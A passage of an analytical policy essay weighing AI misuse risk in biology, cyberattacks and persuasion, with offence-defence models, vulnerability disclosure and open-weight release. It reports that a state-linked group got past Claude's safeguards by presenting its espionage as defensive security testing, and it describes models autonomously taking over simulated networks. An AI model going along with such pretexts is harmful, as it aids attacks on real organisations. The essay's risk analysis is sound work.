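Where nobody can test a harm, the evidence is expert judgement. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks in three anonymous rounds, in which they could read one another's reasons and revise their ratings. On average, the experts gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. A catastrophe could mean over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, so an expert who feared a plague might have given the same answer as one who feared an expensive computer virus. As the researchers acknowledge, the figure summarises informed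 worry. It also covers weapons that states build, and it can't isolate what AI adds for one malicious person.

Who receives the uplift matters as much as its size. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) sorts cyber attackers into states, criminals, terrorists, politically motivated hackers, thrill seekers and insiders. States already have skilled teams, while terrorists want destruction but have historically had little technical ability. An AI system that makes novices competent increases the number of people who could do great harm, which the button argument depends on. A system that makes experts faster doesn't increase that number, but it may let them attack more often or attempt something worse. Experts can also get more out of the same system, because they notice when its advice is wrong.

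### Biology

The best evidence on novices comes from a laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial had 153 participants with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 76 had ordinary internet access, and the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters applied to public use. Everyone had a fully equipped laboratory, but nobody told them which methods or materials to use. The assessors didn't know which group a sample came from.

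Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This one-person difference is no evidence that AI hindered anyone and only weak evidence that it didn't help. The researchers calculated that, with so few people finishing, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. In a companion survey, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Both the researchers and the survey respondents overestimated how many novices would succeed and how much AI would help, which is a reason to be cautious about expert judgement where no trial exists to check it.

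Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in an analysis they devised afterwards. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes no effect, but it makes a very large effect unlikely for those models and tasks. Other results also suggested a modest benefit. In growing cells, 69% of the people with AI succeeded, against 55% of the others, and the AI group got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups nevertheless named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

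Unlike participants in the trial, a real attacker would have to obtain the materials, set up a laboratory and join the separate tasks into one project. But participants could consult the models only during study hours, which made the work harder, and many used them clumsily; 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. A determined person with months to practise might have done better.

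AI helps novices far more with computer-based work than with laboratory work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them. A common explanation for the contrast with the laboratory trial is that laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire only by practice. In December 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, sounded more alarmed about laboratory work. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, models were already helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously beyond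 them. That may be true of single procedures but not of the whole sequence that Hong and colleagues tested.

Tacit knowledge is only part of the explanation. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the trial's records for one task, in which participants had to choose pieces of DNA and join them together. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 completed the task, so a lack of practical skill seemed to be the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested wrong pieces along with the right ones, and their notebooks showed that only 29 people had used the right pieces with a suitable method. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the rate the original count implied. The transcripts showed that the models had often given wrong advice.

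The 29 may have been more careful than the others, so better advice wouldn't necessarily have brought everyone up to 41%. Even so, the reanalysis weakens the most reassuring reading of the trial, that a lack of manual skill would hold novices back however good the models became. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. No published laboratory trial seems to have tested novices with those models. The 5.2% figure applies only to the AI of mid-2025, and later models could help beginners more.

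### Cyberattacks

An attack on a computer network needs no laboratory, and a model can carry out most of the steps itself. AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which a complete takeover has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the takeover in April 2026. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a later version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

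The simulation was an easy target. The model began with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. No defenders were watching, much of the usual protective software was missing, and actions that would have set off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but that the test couldn't show whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

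AISI then spent five months building a harder network, "Zero Energy", with stronger security and no planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the results, which AISI published in December 2026.

| Simulated network | Model | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (weakly defended) | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
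| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing. The models devised and tested their own methods of attack, which AISI hadn't seen in its earlier simulations.

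Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several limits of the test. The testers had switched off the safeguards that make public versions refuse such work. The network had automatic protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. It was small and used no cloud services, unlike most company networks today, and one important Windows protection was off for technical reasons. A set-up mistake also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably breach any hardened organisation or escape a capable security team. But he also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in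 AI's Offensive Capabilities*. An attacker who doesn't need a particular victim can choose one with a less secure network.

GPT-6 Astra was less successful in tests on actual software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that measures how well AI models can attack computer systems, reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14% and 17% at each of these levels. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite". The difficulty labels evidently don't match how difficult the challenges are for a model, since GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, but its failure on every Elite challenge suggests that some real targets were still beyond it.

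None of these tests included a human attacker, so evidence on how people use such models must come from real attacks. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its service in September 2025 and published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) two months later. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack* explains that the group got past Claude's safeguards by presenting the operation as a security company's defensive testing.

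Claude's share of the work doesn't tell us the uplift, because nobody knows what the group would have achieved without it. If people did only 10% to 20% of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations, provided labour had been the limit. That would be a large uplift to experts. The case is poor evidence about novices, since a state-sponsored group knows which targets are worth attacking and what to do with stolen information. The account also comes from Anthropic, whose product the attackers used, though the company had little to gain by exaggerating how easily they had fooled Claude.

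By late 2026 such attacks were no longer new. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. The British attack took some of the Department for Work and Pensions' online services offline for days, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. These attacks might have succeeded without AI, and even a serious interruption to benefits is far less harmful than the outcome in the button story. Lohn notes a widespread view that the effects of cyberattacks have so far been small and reversible, although an attack could in principle cause a disaster elsewhere, such as by disabling something that keeps people alive.

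### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, compared AI systems with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the main experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, discussed it with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, had paid research time and could win £1,000. They shifted opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems shifted opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

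In a separate experiment, an AI was also better than professional fundraisers at persuading people to give money. After the conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7 pence.

Much of the AI's persuasive advantage over human debaters seems to come from writing more and faster. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in a minute and a half. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were true, and listeners mostly couldn't tell which were false.

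The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, there was no detectable difference after four and a half months.

This capability fits the button analogy badly. A conversation that moves one stranger a few points on a policy question does hardly any harm, so an attacker would need an enormous number of conversations to do great harm. AI removes the limit on labour. A million conversations of 14 minutes, the median length in the experiments on opinion, would take one canvasser about 117 years of full-time work, but an AI system could hold them all at once. The attacker would still need to find a million people willing to chat for 14 minutes,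 and the participants in these experiments were paid. A campaign on that scale also takes time, so opponents may notice it and respond with the same tools, which isn't possible in the button analogy.

The analogy would fit better if the persuader needed only one listener, such as an employee who controls something dangerous. Hackenburg and colleagues do mention coercive campaigns against individuals among the possible misuses. But their experiments measured average changes in strangers' opinions, so they provide little evidence about whether an AI could talk a particular person into a serious crime. Fraud and mass propaganda may still be good reasons to restrict a persuasive system, but as with spam, the harm comes from many messages that each do little.

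### How fast the gap is closing

AISI's cyber tests give the clearest measure of how fast AI's cyber abilities are improving. They estimate the length of the longest task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends and solved nearly all the longest tasks, so AISI could not tell whether progress had sped up permanently or made a single jump. The set contained only six tasks of eight hours or more. Zero Energy was meant to stay difficult for longer. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first attempt, Engadget reports.

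A cyber capability without safeguards is therefore already almost as easy to use as a button, at least against a poorly defended network. An attack takes about a day and requires only a computer and a few hundred dollars. The user must still get into the network, stay ahead of any defenders and obtain a model without safeguards, though open models trailed the best ones by only six to ten months in AISI's 2025 tests, and the gap has since narrowed. The analogy is weakest on the size of the harm. Taking over one company's network falls far short of premise 1, and whether a single person could turn many takeovers into a catastrophe depends on how well everyone else uses the same capability for defence.

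AI is already more persuasive than human experts, but further progress would do little to let an attacker persuade people on demand as long as the main limit is how many people will listen.

In biology, one successful attack could do far more damage than any likely computer intrusion, but the attacker still has to find materials, a place to work and the skill to use them. The speed of change is also hardest to judge in biology. Models stopped making several important mistakes within about a year, but better advice doesn't make cells grow faster or supply equipment. A single trial can't show a trend, but if someone repeated it with current models and a fifth of the novices finished the core tasks, instead of one in twenty, the case for premise 1 would be much stronger.

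## Whether wide access helps attackers or defenders more

The third premise of the button argument is that defences will not prevent the harm or repair it in time. This is true in the original story because the button does nothing except harm. If its owner could also use it to build a shield that stops some attacks, giving everybody a button would arm more attackers but also protect more of their possible victims.

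Whether wide access to a capability makes people safer depends on how many attackers would get it anyway and on how well the defenses built with it work. Suppose ten people would attack if everyone had the capability, and two would still steal or build it if the developer withheld it. If the developer withholds it, nobody has the defenses and both attacks succeed. With wide access, if the defenses stop nine attacks in ten, only one succeeds, so wide access is safer. If they stop only half, five succeed and withholding is safer. With these numbers, wide access is safer only if the defenses stop more than 80% of attacks. A developer could also give the capability only to chosen defenders, which would work if it could find them and if their defenses protected everyone else.

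Scholars of war use the term "offence–defence balance" for the relative ease of attacking and defending. A common measure is how much an attacker must spend, relative to the defender, to win. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome defences that cost $1 million, defence has a three-to-one advantage. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) points out that a technology has no single balance, because the balance depends on who is fighting, how, and for what.

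Whether wide access helps attackers or defenders more is especially hard to judge in computer security. Lohn collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders. For example, attackers need only one success and can choose the target and the moment, but defenders design the network and can observe what happens in it. He concluded that the field has too many aspects to give a single answer about which side AI will help.

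Some people doubt that technology shifts the balance much, and cite a graph of deaths in conflict that has no clear long-run trend. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* replies that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance. Nuclear weapons, for example, strongly favour the attacker, yet they have killed nobody in war since 1945, perhaps because governments fear retaliation. That fear wouldn't restrain the people whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual.

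### What attackers would learn anyway

When OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 in 2019, it described the staged release as an experiment in "responsible disclosure". The phrase comes from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw tell the software's maker before telling the public. OpenAI's critics also used arguments from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of GPT-2 to show that a malicious person could easily do the same. A team at the University of Washington released Grover, a model designed to write fake news, arguing that attackers would build such models anyway and defenders needed one to study.

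In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) thought that both sides of the debate relied too heavily on arguments about software flaws. Arguments that are sound for software flaws may fail for AI, so they set out what determines whether publishing a piece of research helps attackers or defenders more.

Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from one another, and whether they could use it. The people who gain most are in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the research but not to have done it themselves. A well-funded state laboratory may learn nothing from a paper that a small criminal gang finds very useful, so publishing can still be risky when the most capable attackers already know what the paper says. An AI model that carries out the task extends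 the zone to people with very little skill. Shevlane and Dafoe describe the same effect with ready-made hacking code, which beginners can run without understanding it.

Some argue that researchers should not use the common excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and should instead ask what decision the whole field ought to make. This is sensible advice in a profession that can agree on a rule, since otherwise everyone could use everyone else as an excuse. It is less helpful to a company whose rivals have already refused to follow the rule, because the company controls only its own release.

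How much publication helps defenders depends partly on whether it tells them anything new. If there is only one obvious way to misuse a technology, defenders already know about it and don't need a warning. Large companies such as Facebook employ many AI researchers and might well reach the same insight on their own. Publication helps defenders most when it leads more people to work on a solution, and when a solution exists and is cheap to put in place everywhere.

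A dispute about locks shows how much that last condition matters. In 2003 a computer-security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from any one of its ordinary keys. Publishing such a flaw would have been normal in his own field, but locksmiths called him irresponsible. A software company can send a correction to all its customers overnight, whereas fixing this flaw would have meant replacing the locks in every affected building. In other cases the knowledge itself is of little use to defenders. The design of a uranium centrifuge helps a country make a bomb, but it doesn't help anyone protect themselves from one.

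Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research makes misuse worse on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They counted only effects on security, leaving out science, economic growth and the other benefits of openness. They were writing in 2020, when the worrying examples were fake text, fake voices and drones. A present-day model that finds software flaws is much closer to the case of publishing those flaws, where they thought openness usually helps.

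Releasing a model that can find software flaws still differs from reporting a single flaw, because the release in effect reveals a large number of weaknesses in many companies' software. Nobody has fixed these weaknesses yet, whereas a fix is often ready when a researcher reports a single flaw.

### When both sides find more flaws

The outcome depends on how many of those flaws each side finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe studied what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. Their first example is a country building a wall along its border. Half a wall is nearly useless because invaders can go around it, so completing the wall makes it far more than twice as effective. In 1940 Germany invaded France by going around the end of the Maginot Line, a chain of fortifications that France had not extended along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. The invasion might well have been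 harder if both countries had had twice the resources.

Their model of software works the same way. A program has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random, and the defender fixes everything it finds. The attacker can use only the flaws the defender missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is A × (1 − D/N).

Suppose there are 100 flaws and both sides are equally good at finding them. If each finds ten, the attacker can use nine, because the two lists hardly overlap. If each finds 50, the attacker can use 25. If each finds 80, the number falls to 16, and if each finds all 100 it falls to zero. Better tools therefore help the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and after that they help the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. They identify four conditions that together are enough to produce it:

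- An attack fails at any point that the defender has fully protected.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully protect every point.
- With less investment, the attacker can find points with too little protection.
- The whole attack fails if it fails at every point, and does real damage if it succeeds at one.

Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping its missile, ten interceptors facing ten missiles let one through on average, and a hundred facing a hundred let ten through. A ship would be safe only behind a solid wall of interceptors, but the interceptors would collide with one another. More investment on both sides therefore keeps helping the attacker.

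The software model leaves out the new flaws that programmers add whenever they write code. In practice, defenders must find flaws faster than programmers create them. The model also assumes that a flaw found by one side is no more or less likely to be found by the other. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that automated tools may overlap more than people do in the flaws they find, and that any such overlap helps the defender. This is a good argument for giving software makers the same AI models that attackers have, since a maker who runs the attacker's model first will probably find much of what the attacker would find.

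The most important assumption for AI is that the defender fixes every flaw it finds. In practice, the maker writes a fix, called a patch, and users have to install it. The table shows how many flaws an attacker could use against a typical system if users installed only some of the patches.

| Flaws that each side finds, out of 100 | Users install every patch | Users install half | Users install a quarter |
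|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 50 | 25 | 38 | 44 |
| 80 | 16 | 48 | 64 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 75 |

As the tools improve, the number of usable flaws eventually falls only if users install more than half the patches, and even then it never reaches zero. If they install 90%, for example, ten of the hundred flaws remain usable even after the defender has found them all. The optimistic half of Garfinkel and Dafoe's result therefore depends on users installing patches as well as on makers finding the flaws.

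### When to publish a flaw

Computer-security researchers have argued for decades about how to disclose the flaws they find. Some favour full disclosure, which means telling everyone at once so that users can protect themselves and the maker can't ignore the problem. Others favour coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately and publishes after an agreed delay. One of the students who copied GPT-2 compared OpenAI's delay of several months unfavourably with the delay for software flaws, which he said was often about one month.

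Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, worked out how long a software flaw should stay secret before it is disclosed. In their model, a planner acting for the public sets this period, and the software's maker then decides when to release a patch. The maker doesn't bear all the harm its customers suffer, so without a deadline it tends to release the patch later than the public would want. Shortening the period can therefore benefit the public, up to a point.

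An invented example shows the trade-off between publishing a software flaw and keeping it secret. While the flaw is secret, the few attackers who discover it do one unit of harm a day. Once it is published, many more attackers know about it and the harm rises to ten units a day until a patch is out. The maker takes 30 days to write the patch if publication or a deadline puts it under pressure, and 90 days otherwise. Immediate publication then causes 300 units of harm, permanent secrecy causes 90, and a 30-day deadline causes 30. A 20-day deadline causes 120, because the flaw is public for ten days before the patch arrives.

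AI increases the harm done while a flaw is secret, because it makes flaws easier to find. If attackers were already doing eight units of harm a day before publication, the total harm would be 240 units with a 30-day deadline, 300 with immediate publication and 720 with permanent secrecy. The deadline is still best, but now only slightly better than publishing at once, and secrecy has become by far the worst. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which disclosure can be the best policy only when hackers can easily search for unknown flaws.

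The example counts harm only until the patch is released, but harm continues after that. *Network Security*, another economic model, explains that a patch protects only the customers who install it, while its release helps hackers work out what the flaw was. Customers who delay installing it may therefore be in more danger after the release than before.

The same reasoning supports giving defenders a powerful model before the public, though it is harder to decide how long the delay should be. A software maker that receives a report of a flaw knows what to fix, and everyone can see when the patch is ready. But a model that can find thousands of flaws affects thousands of makers and users, who will not all be ready at the same time.

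### How quickly defenders install patches

The US government's cybersecurity agency keeps a catalogue of security flaws that attackers are known to be using, which are the flaws organisations have most reason to fix. The telecommunications company Verizon tracked these flaws in the 2026 edition of its yearly study of security breaches. The more than 13,000 organisations it studied fully fixed only 26% of them in 2025, compared with 38% the year before, CyberScoop reports. The median time to patch a flaw completely rose from 32 days to 43.

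AI probably didn't cause this decline. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws, and attributes the decline to slow and incomplete patching. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, describes defenders who work harder than ever and still fall behind. His company, Qualys, supplied Verizon with over a billion patching records and also sells security software, so it has some interest in the problem looking serious. Still, if defenders couldn't keep up before AI began finding flaws in large numbers, finding more flaws won't help them by itself.

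Attackers have meanwhile become faster. Google's security teams measure the average time between the release of a patch and the first attack on the flaw it fixes. It was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. By 2024 it had fallen to minus one day, and the estimate for 2025 is minus seven, meaning attacks began on average a week before the patch was released. Even so, Kutscher (2026) wrote in *M-Trends 2026* that his firm, Mandiant, didn't consider 2025 the year AI directly caused breaches. Most successful intrusions still came from ordinary human and organisational failures.

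The average covers only flaws that attackers did use, so it doesn't mean that they find every flaw before its maker does. But when they do find one first, defenders have no patch to install, which is a different problem from slow patching. The only real remedy is for the maker to find the flaw sooner. Wide access to a model that finds flaws would help makers do that, and secrecy would do little good because the attackers already know about the flaw.

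Such a model helps an organisation with a 43-day backlog much less, because the organisation needs staff to test patches and permission to interrupt its services while it installs them. AI could help with this work too. Google Cloud expects AI agents to find unknown flaws and help makers patch them before attackers can exploit them, but it also expects attackers to use AI to search for flaws and exploit them faster. The outcome will depend on who has to act. The owner of a website can correct it for all visitors at once, while a small hospital with old equipment and no security team may still be vulnerable a year later. Lohn notes that smaller organisations cannot afford large teams or the best people.

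### Software, germs and faked voices

Software is a favourable case for defenders. A program has a limited number of flaws, a patch usually removes a flaw completely, and a maker can send the patch to millions of machines for almost nothing. Most failures come from slow installation, which money and better habits could speed up.

Pathogens are much harder to defend against. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that some viruses are very difficult to vaccinate against, and that HIV still has no vaccine. Even when a vaccine is possible, somebody has to test it, manufacture it and inject people one by one. The first people outside clinical trials received a fully tested Covid vaccine almost a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and that was exceptionally fast. AI might greatly speed up vaccine design without speeding up the other steps much.

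Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens to future work, but their conditions suggest why more investment on both sides might not favour defenders. Defenders can't prepare a vaccine for every germ that someone might design, whereas they might be able to find and fix every flaw in a program that has 100. Better ventilation and protective masks would cover many germs at once, and enough of them could shift the balance towards defenders. Builders can install air filters without knowing how to make a virus, so withholding the ability to design dangerous viruses does little to hinder this kind of defence. Withholding the ability to find software flaws hinders defenders more, because programmers need it to fix their code.

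Some defenders need the dangerous biological knowledge, including researchers who develop vaccines and treatments. But they are fairly few, and they work at institutions that an AI developer could identify. Millions of people maintain software, and many are volunteers unknown to AI developers. The argument that defenders need wide access is therefore weaker for biology than for software, because public access would add fewer defenders and an AI developer could reach most of them without it.

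Another reason deception is difficult to defend against is that it exploits ordinary parts of social life. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The fraud worked because people recognise one another by voice, a useful habit that nobody can patch like a software flaw. Telling everyone to be suspicious may also lead people to stop believing true information.

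Software that detects fakes would help, but attackers can adapt to it. When Grover's developers filtered out the articles that their own detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect unless they trained the detector on many new examples. A detector for faked voices might also have to listen to everybody's calls, and it would sometimes misclassify real people as machines. Attackers may also switch methods. As automatic protections improved, email fraud fell to 6% of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025 and voice fraud rose to 11%, although these figures don't separate human callers from artificial ones.

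Institutions can still protect themselves in particular places. A company can require a second person to approve large payments, which stops a fraud that uses a faked voice even if nobody recognises the fake. A bank can sometimes recover the money afterwards, and a newspaper can correct a false story. As with persuasion, a single use seldom does enough damage to meet the first premise of the button argument. A pathogen that spreads before anyone has a vaccine meets both the first and third premises.

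### The case for open weights

Supporters of open weights usually start from the software case. In 2026 Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Intel, Amazon, Meta, Hugging Face and over a hundred other companies signed an open letter in favour of open-weight AI. Alexander (2026), in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, sums up the supporters' argument in the slogan "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". They argue that bad people will get open models whatever the law says, and that good people can use them to defend themselves. Supporters also value owning a model rather than borrowing one on a company's terms.

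The signatories think that withholding open models would stop few attackers and that the defenses these models make possible are good. Several signatories would profit from open models, since Nvidia and Intel sell chips to run them on, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and the defensive benefits are real. A hospital or a bank can run an open model on its private systems without sending sensitive code to an outside company, and a volunteer who maintains widely used software can check it without asking anyone's permission.

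Anthropic did not sign the letter. It said it supported open-weight models without dangerous capabilities, but Alexander reports that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking capabilities within a year. If they do, Anthropic's position would exclude many of the models the letter's supporters most want.

In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposed a different way to help defenders. His "defensive acceleration" means deliberately speeding up technologies that make protection easier than attack, such as cleaner indoor air and more secure software. He also preferred defences that don't need a central authority to run them. His proposal involves choosing between technologies, though people often treat it as a case for releasing everything. Opening a dual-use model speeds up both attack and defence. A government could pay for air filters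 and ask developers to withhold a model that designs viruses without contradicting itself.

*You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that technologies have no built-in tendency towards defence or attack. Anti-missile systems, for example, look purely defensive but can be very destabilising, because a country that feels safe behind them may be more willing to strike first, and its neighbours know this. The post concludes that peace comes more from statecraft than from invention, though it grants that some defensive acceleration in AI and biotechnology is very promising if done carefully and on a large enough scale. The objection is stronger for rival states than for a lone attacker, and weaker for defences such as better ventilation in schools, which give neighbouring countries no reason to start a war.

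A more practical objection to both Buterin's proposal and the open letter is that more users add protection only if they use the model for defense. A million people might download a model that finds software flaws, use it to write letters and leave their own computers unpatched. The few who want to attack will certainly use its dangerous capability. Supporters can reply that most users needn't do anything, because one programmer who fixes a popular program protects everyone who uses it. That is true of programs that update themselves. For other programs, Verizon's figures show how long a fix can take to reach users, even when attackers are already using the flaw.

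Alexander would be surprised if the defenders won, but he opposes trying to ban open weights in advance. He argues that governments neglect approaching dangers and then react strongly to the first disaster, so political effort beforehand is worthwhile only if acting after the first disaster would be too late. He doesn't think that is true of hacking, since criminals would do billions of dollars of damage and governments would then step in. He makes the same argument about bioterrorism, with less confidence. He expects AI to make bioterrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and he thinks an attack that kills two people instead of one would be enough to bring about a ban. He concedes that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that there might not be an attack between those two points.

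A ban would also leave every downloaded copy of earlier models in use, so his plan works only if the first attack comes while those models are still too weak to cause a catastrophe. That is likely for hacking, because criminals try new tools every day, but much less certain for biology, where years can pass between serious attempts.

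## Whom withholding delays

Premise 4 of the button argument is that withholding a capability keeps it from those who would do great harm with it. For most AI capabilities this is true only for a time, because people can get them in other ways. Some people can do so quickly and others hardly at all, so a developer that withholds a capability might delay a hospital's security team for longer than the gang it meant to stop.

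### Other ways to get a capability

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) lists several substitutes, meaning other ways to get much the same capability as a withheld AI system. A well-funded group can develop a comparable system itself, steal the trained weights, or find an employee who will leak them. It can imitate a hosted model by training another model on its answers to a great many questions, a technique called distillation. It can also buy access from a middleman who has an approved account, or wait for a rival or foreign developer to release something just as good.

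A developer has some control over most of these routes. Better security slows thieves, and checks on customers make distillation and resale harder. But a developer can't stop a competitor from publishing its own model, and governments have only partial control over that. American limits on chip exports may slow the training of future Chinese models, as Commey points out, but they can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained. China's rules for domestic AI services give nobody the power to recall copies abroad.

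A substitute only has to match the withheld model at the task the attacker has in mind. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes an October 2026 experiment with GLM-5.3, an open model made by the Chinese company Z.ai. The makers of the Firefox browser had published security fixes that had not yet reached users, and GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. A criminal who wants to break into browsers this way doesn't need a stronger model, but one who wants to take over a well-defended network may, because a model that is good at finding flaws can be poor at carrying out a whole intrusion.

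### How far open models trail

Epoch AI measured how long people have to wait for an open model comparable to the best closed one, using an index that combines many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been clearly better. The average gap was four months, slightly more than the three months it had found for January 2023 to October 2025. This method counts a statistical near-tie as catching up. If the open model has to score higher outright, the gap is six months.

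In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the cyber capabilities of two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with those of closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On the simulated company network "The Last Ones", it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and further behind on the network.

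Newer figures fall in much the same range. Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka counted the days that open models took to reach scores closed models had already achieved. He put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177.

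| Measurement | Open model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability, January to May 2026 | The best on each day | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| AISI, short cyber tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, cyber index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months |
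| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | About 6 months |

The tests in the table differ too much to show a trend. AISI's comparison suggests that the gap in cyber capabilities narrowed after 2025, while Epoch AI's suggests that the gap in general ability widened a little.

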